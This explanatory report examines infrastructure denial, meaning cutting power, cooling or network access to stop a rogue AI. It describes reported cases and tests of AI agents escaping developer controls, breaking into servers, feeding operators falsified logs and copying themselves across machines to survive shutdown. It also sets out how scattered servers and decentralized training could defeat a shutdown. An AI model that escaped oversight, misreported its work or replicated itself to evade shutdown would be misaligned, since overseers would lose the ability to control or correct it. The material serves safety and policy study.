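# Cutting power, cooling and network connections to stop a rogue AI

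## What a running AI system needs and who controls it

Infrastructure denial means stopping an AI system by cutting the electricity, cooling or network connection that its hardware needs. Writers on AI safety discuss it as a last resort against a rogue AI, a system that acts outside the control of its developer (the company that built it), its deployer (the business that put it to work) and any public authority. A developer normally stops its own system in software, by ending the process or revoking its credentials, and the hardware keeps running. Infrastructure denial is for cases where nobody is both able and willing to do that.

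The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps) escaped OpenAI's controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI would control those procedures, and the US government has no dependable equivalent for machines that belong to others. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concluded that neither federal nor state officials could cut an escaped system's power both quickly and lawfully.

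### Rogue AI and loss of control

The event that produces a rogue AI is usually called loss of control. The Brown paper takes its definition from the research institute RAND. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those cases somebody can order the owner to act. A rogue AI may have an owner who is unable to comply.

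The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a narrower definition, which Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. It covers only systems that operate outside anyone's control and over which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". That definition suits planning for catastrophes, but the RAND wording is more useful for deciding whether to cut power. Colgan and colleagues find the case for a power cut strongest in the middle of the range, where a moderately capable system runs on identified hardware and no developer can shut down the software. In a civilizational emergency, they reason, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles anyway.

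### Weights, training and inference

Physically, a rogue AI consists of a file and the machines that run it. The file holds the model weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. Training sets those numbers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 calculations, which companies spread over hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which the chips run a prompt through the weights to produce a response. One response takes about 10^14 calculations. On those figures, a training run takes as much computation as a trillion responses.

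Colgan and colleagues point out that inference needs much less compute (processing capacity, mostly AI chips) than training, so a rogue system could run in many places too small to have trained it, and small sites are harder to spot. For some models, a single server is enough. Switching off the machines stops both training and inference, but the model file stays on the disk, and a copy on another disk works just as well.

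### From the power line to the chip

Electricity commonly arrives at a large data center at 13,800 volts and has to come down to about 1 volt by the time it reaches a processor. *EasyRider* (2026), an engineering paper on power swings during training, describes the steps. An on-site substation lowers the voltage and feeds the switchgear, a bank of heavy breakers. The current then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (essentially large batteries with electronics), distribution units that divide it among the rows of machines, and branch circuits that run to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside the rack, a power supply unit and a set of voltage regulators next to the chip lower the voltage the rest of the way.

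Some electricity is lost at each conversion. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives losses ranging from 2–3% in the site's distribution to 8–12% in the regulators. Compounded, these losses turn about 15–23% of the electricity to heat before it reaches the processor core.

Several parties control the power to an AI system. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, can tell a utility to shed load, and the utility can disconnect the site. On site, the data center operator's staff can open the main switchgear, or cut off a row at its distribution unit or a single rack at its branch circuit. The server's owner can switch it off by hand, or over the network if the management software still responds.

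A breaker's location matters as much as who owns it, because opening a breaker does not cut off backup power downstream of it. The utility's breaker is upstream of the site's backup power. When a conventional data center loses utility power, batteries take the load for a few seconds and on-site generators then carry it for several hours, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). Some AI campuses also have behind-the-meter power, meaning generation on the customer's side of the utility's meter. A breaker at the rack has little or no backup downstream of it.

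### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and fans alone cannot remove it from a dense rack. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the alternative, in which coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat out of the rack. The coolant passes the heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the machine rooms to a chiller. The chiller works like a refrigerator and releases the heat outdoors, either by drawing air across its coils or through another water loop and a tower where some of the water evaporates. Data centers with much lower densities can use large fans and air conditioners.

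Epoch AI estimates that a site full of NVIDIA GB200 systems draws, at peak, 2.44 watts for every watt that goes to the AI chips. The other 1.44 watts go to the rest of the server hardware, network switches, cooling equipment and power conversion losses.

The data center operator owns nearly all of the cooling equipment and can stop the pumps or the chillers from a control room. This is also true in colocation, where a data center rents space, power and cooling to customers who own the machines. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists chillers, cooling towers, pumps, heat exchangers and piping as centralized equipment. Stopping a chiller may therefore warm every customer's machines, while closing the valve at one rack affects only that rack. A water company could shut off the supply to evaporative towers, but this would have much less effect on a site with air-cooled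 chillers, which reuse far more of their water. The pumps and fans also need electricity, so cutting all power to the building, including backup power, stops the cooling along with the chips.

### From the server to the internet

Data leaves a server over a cable to a switch in or near the rack, then crosses the building's internal network to the routers where outside carriers' fibre comes in. In a colocation site, the building's operator usually installs the cross-connect, a short cable that joins the customer's equipment to the carrier's. The carrier passes the traffic on through a transit provider, which sells connection to the rest of the internet, or through an internet exchange, where many networks hand traffic directly to one another.

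The customer can unplug its own network cable, and the colocation operator can disconnect the customer, but a carrier can close only its own route. Colgan and colleagues say a forced disconnection would involve transit providers, internet exchanges and the colocation operator. They see this number of parties as a weakness, because one missed path can defeat the whole effort.

A rogue AI could do most kinds of work from almost any building with a network connection, because distance adds little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words.

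### How large the machines are in 2026

A server with eight AI chips can be assumed to draw about 10 kW, roughly the average use of eight American households by Ostrovsky's figure for one. A whole rack in a data center without AI hardware commonly draws the same. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, which Epoch AI calls the industry standard, is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kW; 130 kW is a fair working figure. *EasyRider* reports that newer standards prepare for 1 MW power units beside the racks.

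In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power (what the computing hardware can draw), or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. By comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW. The largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at 1,246 MW. Next were Amazon's New Carlisle campus, built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and Oracle's Stargate Abilene, for OpenAI, at 824 MW.

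These are outside estimates, mostly from satellite images and permits, and they change quickly. Earlier the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW. Epoch AI reckons that about one in five of its estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Sites also seldom run at full capacity; Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of it. Even so, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

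### Three test targets

Three imaginary targets, far apart on this scale, serve as tests for every kind of cut.

The rack is a single 130 kW NVL72-class cabinet that a customer runs in leased space at a colocation site. Colgan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it at a colocation data center. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The colocation operator has had no involvement with the model, but it controls the circuit and the cable. The utility has no breaker that would cut power to this rack without also cutting it to the neighbours.

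The campus is a single site with 100 MW of total power, enough for about 75,000 homes according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI assumes that big cloud companies use 1.2 units of site power per unit of IT power (1.4 elsewhere), which leaves 100 / 1.2 = 83 MW for computing. At 130 kW and 72 chips per rack, that can power at most about 640 racks, or 46,000 chips. Network switches and management machines also draw on the 83 MW. If they add 14% to the servers' own demand, as Epoch AI estimates, the campus can power about 560 racks, or 40,500 chips. With a ratio of 1.4 and the same 14%, it can power roughly 35,000 chips.

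Abilene's published figures work out at about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. The H100 is an older NVIDIA chip that serves as the common unit of computing capacity. At that density, the 83 MW campus would hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI says xAI used to train Grok 4, its flagship model of 2025. The campus is still modest by the standards of late 2026, with about half the average power of the 99 tracked sites and a fifteenth that of Colossus 2.

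The scattered servers are 1,000 machines in many different places, each drawing 10 kW and holding eight chips. Together they draw 10 MW before cooling and hold about 8,000 chips. That is a tenth of the campus's electricity and perhaps a fifth of its chips, though judging by their power draw, the chips are probably an older and slower generation. No single party can cut off all the servers, because each has its own power supply and network connection, and perhaps its own owner. To a utility, each server's electricity demand looks like that of a handful of houses.

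| Target | Power for computing | Power for the site | AI chips | Who can cut it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rack | 130 kW | about 156 kW at a ratio of 1.2 | 72 | Colocation operator; customer |
| The campus | about 83 MW | 100 MW | 35,000–46,000 | Site operator; the utility only if backup and on-site power fail |
| The scattered servers | 10 MW | 12 MW or more | about 8,000 | Nobody |

### Fixed machines and portable files

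People disagree about whether controlling a rogue AI's power, cooling and network connections means controlling the AI. The disagreement is over how much hardware the system needs and whether a copy of it already exists elsewhere.

Supporters of being able to cut off AI data centers can point out that large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of diesel generators and substations, and says that even a site that starts out on its own power almost always gets a grid connection eventually. A campus also cannot be moved. The Abilene campus covers 875 acres and takes around two years to build, and even xAI's 140 MW site, known for its fast construction, took 122 days. Owners generally need permits and, eventually, a utility's agreement. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together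 held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Gruetzemacher bases a response plan on this dependence, listing data centers, networks and power supply among what the plan calls an advanced AI's survival dependencies. Gruetzemacher prefers defences that rely on physical and mathematical limits, because an AI cannot get around those by being clever. An AI system may persuade a person or find a flaw in a program, but it cannot run a chip without electricity.

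Cutting power to a building stops only the copy of the model running there. Someone who has the weights and suitable chips can start the same model elsewhere, and the model itself might be able to do so too. Somani and colleagues list autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have already identified in advanced models. Colgan and colleagues, who write about cutting power, concede that if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order, "pulling the plug is unlikely to work". They call a cut from the grid a weak backstop at best. Axios says "there's no single plug to pull" because strong AI systems run across multiple computers.

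Large sites are easier to find, but they hold only part of the world's AI computing power. Data centers below 100 MW are harder to find, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and together they can add up to a lot of power. In late 2025 the 13 large American sites that Epoch AI then tracked held only about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Even when outsiders know where a data center is, they often cannot tell who is using its chips.

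Cutting power, cooling or network connections can also stop an AI without removing the threat. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from acting, from threat neutralization, which removes the threat before containment is lifted. An adversarial system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices, in which case the power company would restore the AI when it restored service.

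## Which activities stop when computing power is cut

Cutting off part of a rogue AI's hardware stops only the activities that the remaining machines cannot support. An authority considering a cut therefore has to estimate how much compute the system's activities need. One server is enough to commit fraud or break into poorly defended computers, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks.

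### A trillion parameters on one server

A model with about one trillion parameters makes a good worked example because anyone can download one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of one such model, Kimi K2.6, in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* also covers the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 525 GB when most of it is stored at 4 bits per parameter and some parts at higher precision. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB. The weights fill a little under half of that, leaving the rest for the conversations in progress. Such a server draws about 10 kW at full load.

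Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word fragment, the unit in which models read and write). It needs as much memory as other large models but does only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one, so a single server can run it at a useful speed.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has measured that speed. The test behind SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, from May 2026, used requests of 8,192 tokens with replies of 1,024. Eight H200s peaked at about 1,170 tokens per second per chip, while each user received 16.7 tokens per second. The first figure appears to count the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes. If so, only a ninth of it is output:

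1,170 × 8 ÷ 9 ≈ 1,040 output tokens per second for the whole server

Dividing by 16.7 gives about 60 simultaneous streams of text. On the newer B200 chip, the same calculation gives about 3,500 output tokens per second and 110 streams. The fastest B200 set-up needed only four chips per copy of the model.

Two other measurements help check the division by nine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts only output tokens and gives 296 to 457 per second for each B300 chip, a step newer than the B200, at 50 tokens per second per user. The B200 figure divided by nine is 433, which is within that range. CloudRift's *Blackwell Dominates*, a vendor's benchmark, gives about 4,300 tokens per second for eight H200s. That is four times the estimate above, but the model was half the size and had much less input per reply. The estimate is probably right to within a factor of a few.

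A server can run more agents than streams, because agents often sit idle while a program runs or a web page loads. But agents also build up long histories, which take up memory. In the Beam tests, an uncompressed model left room on four B300s for only 213,000 tokens of history, which two or three long-running agents could fill. Sixty agents per H200 server is a reasonable working figure, though the real number could be a few dozen or over a hundred.

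Even at the low end of 1,040 tokens per second, one server writes about 90 million tokens a day, or roughly 67 million words.

The same calculation works for the test targets. On a 72-chip rack, SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip for Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. Dividing by nine again gives about 100,000 output tokens per second for the rack, enough for some 3,000 agents at 30 tokens per second each. The 1,000 scattered servers could run about 60,000 agents if they hold H200s, and the campus, with 560 racks, could run about 1.7 million. The rack produces as many tokens as a hundred H200 servers while drawing about an eighth of their power, so the number of kilowatts an authority cuts is a poor guide to how much activity it stops.

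### Fraud and intrusion

Fraud by conversation needs very little compute. The H200 server could read an 8,000-token exchange and write a 1,000-token reply about once a second, or 88,000 times a day. At twenty messages a day per victim, it could keep up with about 4,400 victims. A much smaller model might do as well. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, small open-source models trained specifically to persuade rivalled larger and more expensive ones, and this training raised persuasiveness more than size did. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured shifts in political attitudes, so applying its findings to fraud is an inference.

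Breaking into computers can also begin with little computing power. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on servers that each had one deliberate security flaw. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, ran on a single A100, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020. It gained full control of the target in 58% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. A related 122-billion-parameter model running on two H100s succeeded in 64%.

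These were easy targets, with no web application firewall and no intrusion detection. It is not known how much compute a model needs to get past real defences. The attacker probably needs a stronger model and more attempts, which both take more compute, but a single server can still supply many attempts. Colgan and colleagues imagine a cyber agent that also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and it would not obviously need more than one rack.

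### Copying itself

A system that can copy itself may keep running after the loss of any particular machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines this kind of copying as creating a complete, working replica, with the weights, application code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. Besides copying the files, the system has to find a machine with suitable chips, get into it or rent it, start the model there and keep it running.

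METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, turned these steps into a threat model called rogue replication in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of AI risk. Infrastructure denial is relevant to both activities, since the resources are mostly chips and shutdown mostly means losing power or network access. The analysis was largely a forecast at the time, because no model could perform every step.

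The UK AI Security Institute has since tested the component skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. The benchmark groups these skills into obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on that compute, and persisting there. The tasks include passing a bank-style identity check and buying capacity from a cloud provider. The institute tracked 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks over time. On those tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

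The institute cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of real actions and that each tests one step on its own, whereas a real system would have to complete all the steps in sequence without detection. Models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install copies and keep access. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure.

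Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, then joined the steps together. Their agent had to find the flaw in a test server, steal the login details, copy over a model with its supporting software, start it and get an answer from it. The commercial models could not copy their own weights, which stay with their developers, so they copied the open 122-billion-parameter model instead. The success rates, leaving out refusals, climbed steeply from one release to the next:

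| Model | Released | Working copies / attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, copying itself | open weights | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, copying itself | open weights | 16 / 48 | 33% |

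Leaving out refusals raises the success rates of some of these models. The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all its runs. Refusals are weak protection, though, because anyone with an open-weight model can train it further to stop refusing.

The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, the researchers started the 27-billion-parameter model on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without human intervention, exploiting a different security flaw at each stop. The researchers had prepared all four machines, each with a suitable chip, and had told the agent where to look.

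Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have enough graphics memory, are reachable from the internet and are easy to break into. Few internet-facing servers have enough graphics memory today. At the third hop, the 122-billion-parameter model produced a working copy in 6% of its attempts, so each copy would have to attack about 17 suitable machines before losing its own just to keep the number of copies constant. At Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, one or two would be enough.

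AI companies have meanwhile relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a bad result no longer holds up a release.

METR returned to the question in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust, and it expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. METR notes as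 a limitation that any of the companies could have left the exercise without notice before approving its information for publication.

### Thousands of agents, AI research and a successor

Running a thousand agents takes about 17 H200 servers, or a third of the rack, so the full rack could run about three thousand. Hundreds of thousands would need something like the campus.

Research on AI needs compute for the agents that write the code and, in larger amounts, for the experiments that test it. Suppose that one experiment uses a thousandth of the calculations in a frontier training run, or 10^23. An H100-equivalent is rated at about 10^15 calculations per second and performs perhaps 40% of that in practice. The campus, with 100,000 of them, would finish the experiment in about 40 minutes. The rack, with roughly 170, would need 17 days, and one eight-chip server would need a year. A rogue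 system with only the rack could run 3,000 AI researchers but few of their experiments.

Under the same assumptions, a full frontier run of 10^26 calculations would take about a month on the campus and more than 40 years on the rack. The scattered servers would take about a year if they stood in one building with fast links between them, but it is much less certain that they could complete the run from a thousand separate places. A system might instead train a smaller successor, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, and either would take considerably less time.

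The table below assumes that the cut succeeds completely and that one eight-chip server with a copy of the weights survives elsewhere. Without that server, every activity in the table ends.

| Activity | Compute it needs | Measured or estimated | If the rack goes | If the campus goes | If all scattered servers go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and persuasion | One server or less | Throughput measured; number of victims estimated | Continues, with about 60 agents | Continues, with about 60 agents | Continues, with about 60 agents |
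| Intrusion into computers | One or two chips for weak targets; unknown for defended ones | Measured on test servers only | Continues, more slowly | Continues, more slowly | Continues, more slowly |
| Copying itself | One or two chips, plus a suitable target machine | Measured on test servers only | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Thousands of agents | About 17 H200 servers, or a third of the rack, per thousand | Estimated from measured throughput | Ends | Ends | Ends |
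| AI research | The rack for a few small experiments; the campus for serious work | Estimated | Nearly ends | Nearly ends | Nearly ends |
| Training a frontier successor | About 100,000 H100-equivalents for a month | Estimated | Never feasible there | Ends | Ends, if it was feasible |

The last column is the least realistic, because nobody can cut all of the scattered servers at once. An authority that found and shut down 900 of the 1,000 would leave about 6,000 agents running. Shutting down those 900 would set back AI research a good deal but barely reduce fraud.

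Some effects continue even after computing power is cut completely. Ordinary malicious software that an agent has planted on other people's computers can keep running without a model. Stolen passwords still work, and payments the agent made before the cut have already gone through.

### Whether denial stops scale or existence

The table suggests that if a system runs on the campus and its weights have also reached a server elsewhere, infrastructure denial stops it from running at scale but doesn't eliminate it. Shutting down the campus ends the training run and stops more than a million agents, but the copy elsewhere continues to run sixty.

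Cutting computing power could stop a rogue system entirely if it has no copies elsewhere. METR found that internal rogue deployments were not yet robust, which suggests that this was the usual situation in early 2026. The most capable models are also the hardest to move. Air and colleagues note that a rogue frontier system would first have to smuggle out or recreate its weights, and might then need specialized infrastructure to run. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, would not fit on the H200 server at 4 bits per parameter. If a system loses its only site, whoever controls the building also controls the weights left on its disks.

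The formula fails in the opposite direction for the scattered servers. Cutting their computing power may not stop the system from operating at scale either, since it can lose most of its machines and still run thousands of agents.

Supporters of denial can accept the formula and answer that a rogue system is dangerous because of its scale. Sixty agents resemble a competent criminal gang, which police forces and security teams already deal with. A system that could threaten a government would need to be much larger. Vermeer (2025) supposes in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that such an AI might be deeply integrated with key systems and able to survive without human maintainers. A single hidden server provides neither the integration nor the independence. A system would also need scale to improve itself, and the compute for that is the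 easiest for an authority to find.

Current agents' weaknesses support this view. In METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents did markedly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth or the ability to model an adversary. A small system has to be good at all of these because it lacks the numbers to make up for its mistakes. It also has to pay for its computing. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5–8 an hour, so a server with eight, just enough to hold the trillion-parameter model, costs about $14,000–23,000 a month. A thousand such servers would cost $14–23 million a month, and a criminal income of that size is hard to hide.

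A small system can still do serious harm if it is capable enough. The damage from a break-in depends on whose computers the intruder enters, and an agent inside a hospital or a utility does not need a million others to cause harm. Fraud can also easily bring in enough to rent one server. A system that earns more than its rent can lease more servers, so after an authority cuts it back, it may grow again in places the authority does not know about. Vermeer doubts that the existing technical options would work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world, so even one surviving copy is a serious matter.

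Small machines can also run increasingly capable models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. In the Palisade tests, a 27-billion-parameter model on a single older chip did as well as GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, though the targets were easy. If this trend continues, one surviving server will be able to do more each year.

The disagreement is over whether the harm grows with the number of agents or with the skill of each one. Fraud and research grow with the number of agents, so shutting down most of the hardware removes most of the danger. A break-in at a utility depends more on skill, so stopping 99% of the agents may prevent very little. In that case, a power cut mainly gives victims time to change their passwords and investigators time to look for the remaining copies.

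## Whether a model can be trained outside large data centers

If a rogue system could train a successor on a thousand scattered servers, cutting power to a data center campus would achieve much less. Researchers have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters over the public internet, but those runs used hundreds of times less compute than a frontier run. A rogue system that already has a good model also has ways to improve it that take less compute than training a successor.

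### Why the chips usually sit together

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and read a different part of a large batch of text. Each group computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter so that the model predicts the text better. The groups average their gradients, and every copy makes the same change to its parameters, which completes one step. No group can begin the next step until the averaging has finished, so one slow connection delays every chip. According to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, the chips update each other several times a second.

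Training a model normally requires connections between machines that carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays under ten microseconds, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Internet connections have perhaps a thousandth of that capacity and delays of tens of milliseconds.

If every site holds one copy of the model, it has to send its gradient and receive the average at each step:

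traffic per step = 2 × parameters × bits per number

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, at 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed. With 32-bit numbers, each training step would move 43 trillion bits and take about eight days. DeepSeek V3 needed about 235,000 steps, so the full run would take about 5,000 years. A trillion-parameter model would need to move 64 trillion bits per step, which would take 18 hours even on a 1 Gbit/s line.

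### Training alone and sharing the difference

Most of the recent internet runs are based on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, *DiLoCo*, 2023). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites compare results. Ideally, a site is a group of machines in one place with fast links between them (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, 2025).

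Suppose that M sites all start from the same weights, θ_old. After H steps alone, site m has weights θ_m. Each site computes how far it has moved, the sites average those differences, and all of them adopt the same new weights:

Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

θ_new = θ_old − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

With α set to 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues added momentum, which carries part of the change from previous rounds into the current one, and this greatly improved the result. Training across eight sites then performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

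Later methods also compress the differences. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that trained the largest well-documented model of this kind. A site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences. Each difference sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32. The site adds 95% of what it did not send to the next round's differences, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

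The saving for a 72-billion-parameter model looks like this on a line that uploads at 110 Mbit/s, the speed that Lidin and colleagues assumed:

| What a site uploads | Amount | Time | Average per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients at every step | 288 GB | 5.8 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Full differences every 30 steps | 288 GB | 5.8 hours | 12 minutes |
| Compressed differences every 30 steps | 2 GB | 2.4 minutes | 5 seconds |

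The computing for one step takes about 40 seconds, so only the last row is practical.

Each site must also download what the others sent. With 20 sites, that is about 37 GB per round, or ten minutes at the assumed download speed of 500 Mbit/s. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds for the entire exchange, which is too short for these speeds. Their figure would roughly fit lines eight times faster, as if the speeds were in megabytes per second. At 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down, the chips would wait about 12 minutes for every 20 minutes of work, so they would be busy about 62% of the time, compared with the reported 94.5%. The run worked, but it probably needed better connections than an ordinary household has.

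The download also grows with the number of sites. With a thousand sites, each would need to fetch about 2 TB per round, which takes almost nine hours at 500 Mbit/s. The organizer would need a central machine to do the averaging, or would have to accept partial averages. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces the exact average with approximate mixing between sites, but its experiments only cover models of up to about a billion parameters.

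### Splitting the model and surviving lost sites

In the DiLoCo family of methods, every site must hold a full copy of the model and the working data for training it. This takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter at full precision, or 16 TB for a trillion parameters. Holding one such copy would require about 14 eight-chip H200 servers with fast links between them. A single server can handle a model about the size of Covenant-72B.

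Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, splits the model itself across machines. Each machine holds a few layers, processes a passage of text and sends the intermediate result to a machine with the next layers. For an 8.6-billion-parameter model, that result is about 671 Mbit per passage, which takes several seconds to send on a 200 Mbit/s line. Avraham and colleagues designed the model to send a much smaller set of numbers between machines, which cuts the traffic a hundredfold. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory can then take part in training.

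*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep training when a site drops out. The sites run without waiting for each other. A central program, which needs no AI chips, collects updates in small pieces from whichever sites are available and sends back the merged result. Training can continue with only one site responding. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a run with eight sites kept 88% of its useful work, against 58% for ordinary training that could shrink and regrow around failures. The method was designed for hardware failures, but a site losing power would affect the remaining sites in the same way.

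Spreading training over more sites also means less learning from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI finds that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of six at 10,000 sites. By the same rule, the thousand scattered servers would lose a factor of about four, so the frontier run that would take them a year in one building would take about four years, plus any time spent waiting for data. This may be too pessimistic for large models, since Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no loss of quality with eight sites on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. But none of the best-documented internet runs kept more than about 20 copies of the model in step, so any figure for a thousand is a guess.

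### The largest runs so far

The compute figures below assume six calculations per parameter per token, except the figure for Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues measured. The last column compares each run with a frontier run of 10^26 calculations.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Machines at one time | Calculations | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 servers, 112 H100 chips | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
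| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not stated | 3 × 10^23 | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 servers, about 160 B200 chips | 5 × 10^23 | 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of the company's | 3 × 10^22 | 1/3,200 |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on servers that alternated between 38 minutes of training and about 8 minutes of synchronizing, which took up 18% of the time. Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Both companies approved participants in advance, whereas Covenant AI let anyone join and paid contributors through a blockchain. At least 70 contributors took part in its run.

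The training run for Pluralis-8B, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, is the hardest test of training on ordinary hardware. The 330 outside machines mostly used consumer graphics cards and had a median download speed of 703 Mbit/s. They joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run got 63% as many tokens out of its chips as a comparable data center run. Pluralis kept the first and last parts of the model on its own machines throughout, and those machines supplied about 30% of the computing power.

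Of the four, only Covenant-72B comes near the performance of a conventional model of its size. It answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what random guessing gives. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* judged Covenant-72B to be comparable to a standard model from 2023 or 2024 and interesting mainly for how it was made.

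That run used about 160 B200s, only slightly more than two NVL72 racks hold. Judging from the published batch sizes and round lengths, it appears to have taken roughly 80 days. At that pace, the same network would need over 40 years for a frontier run.

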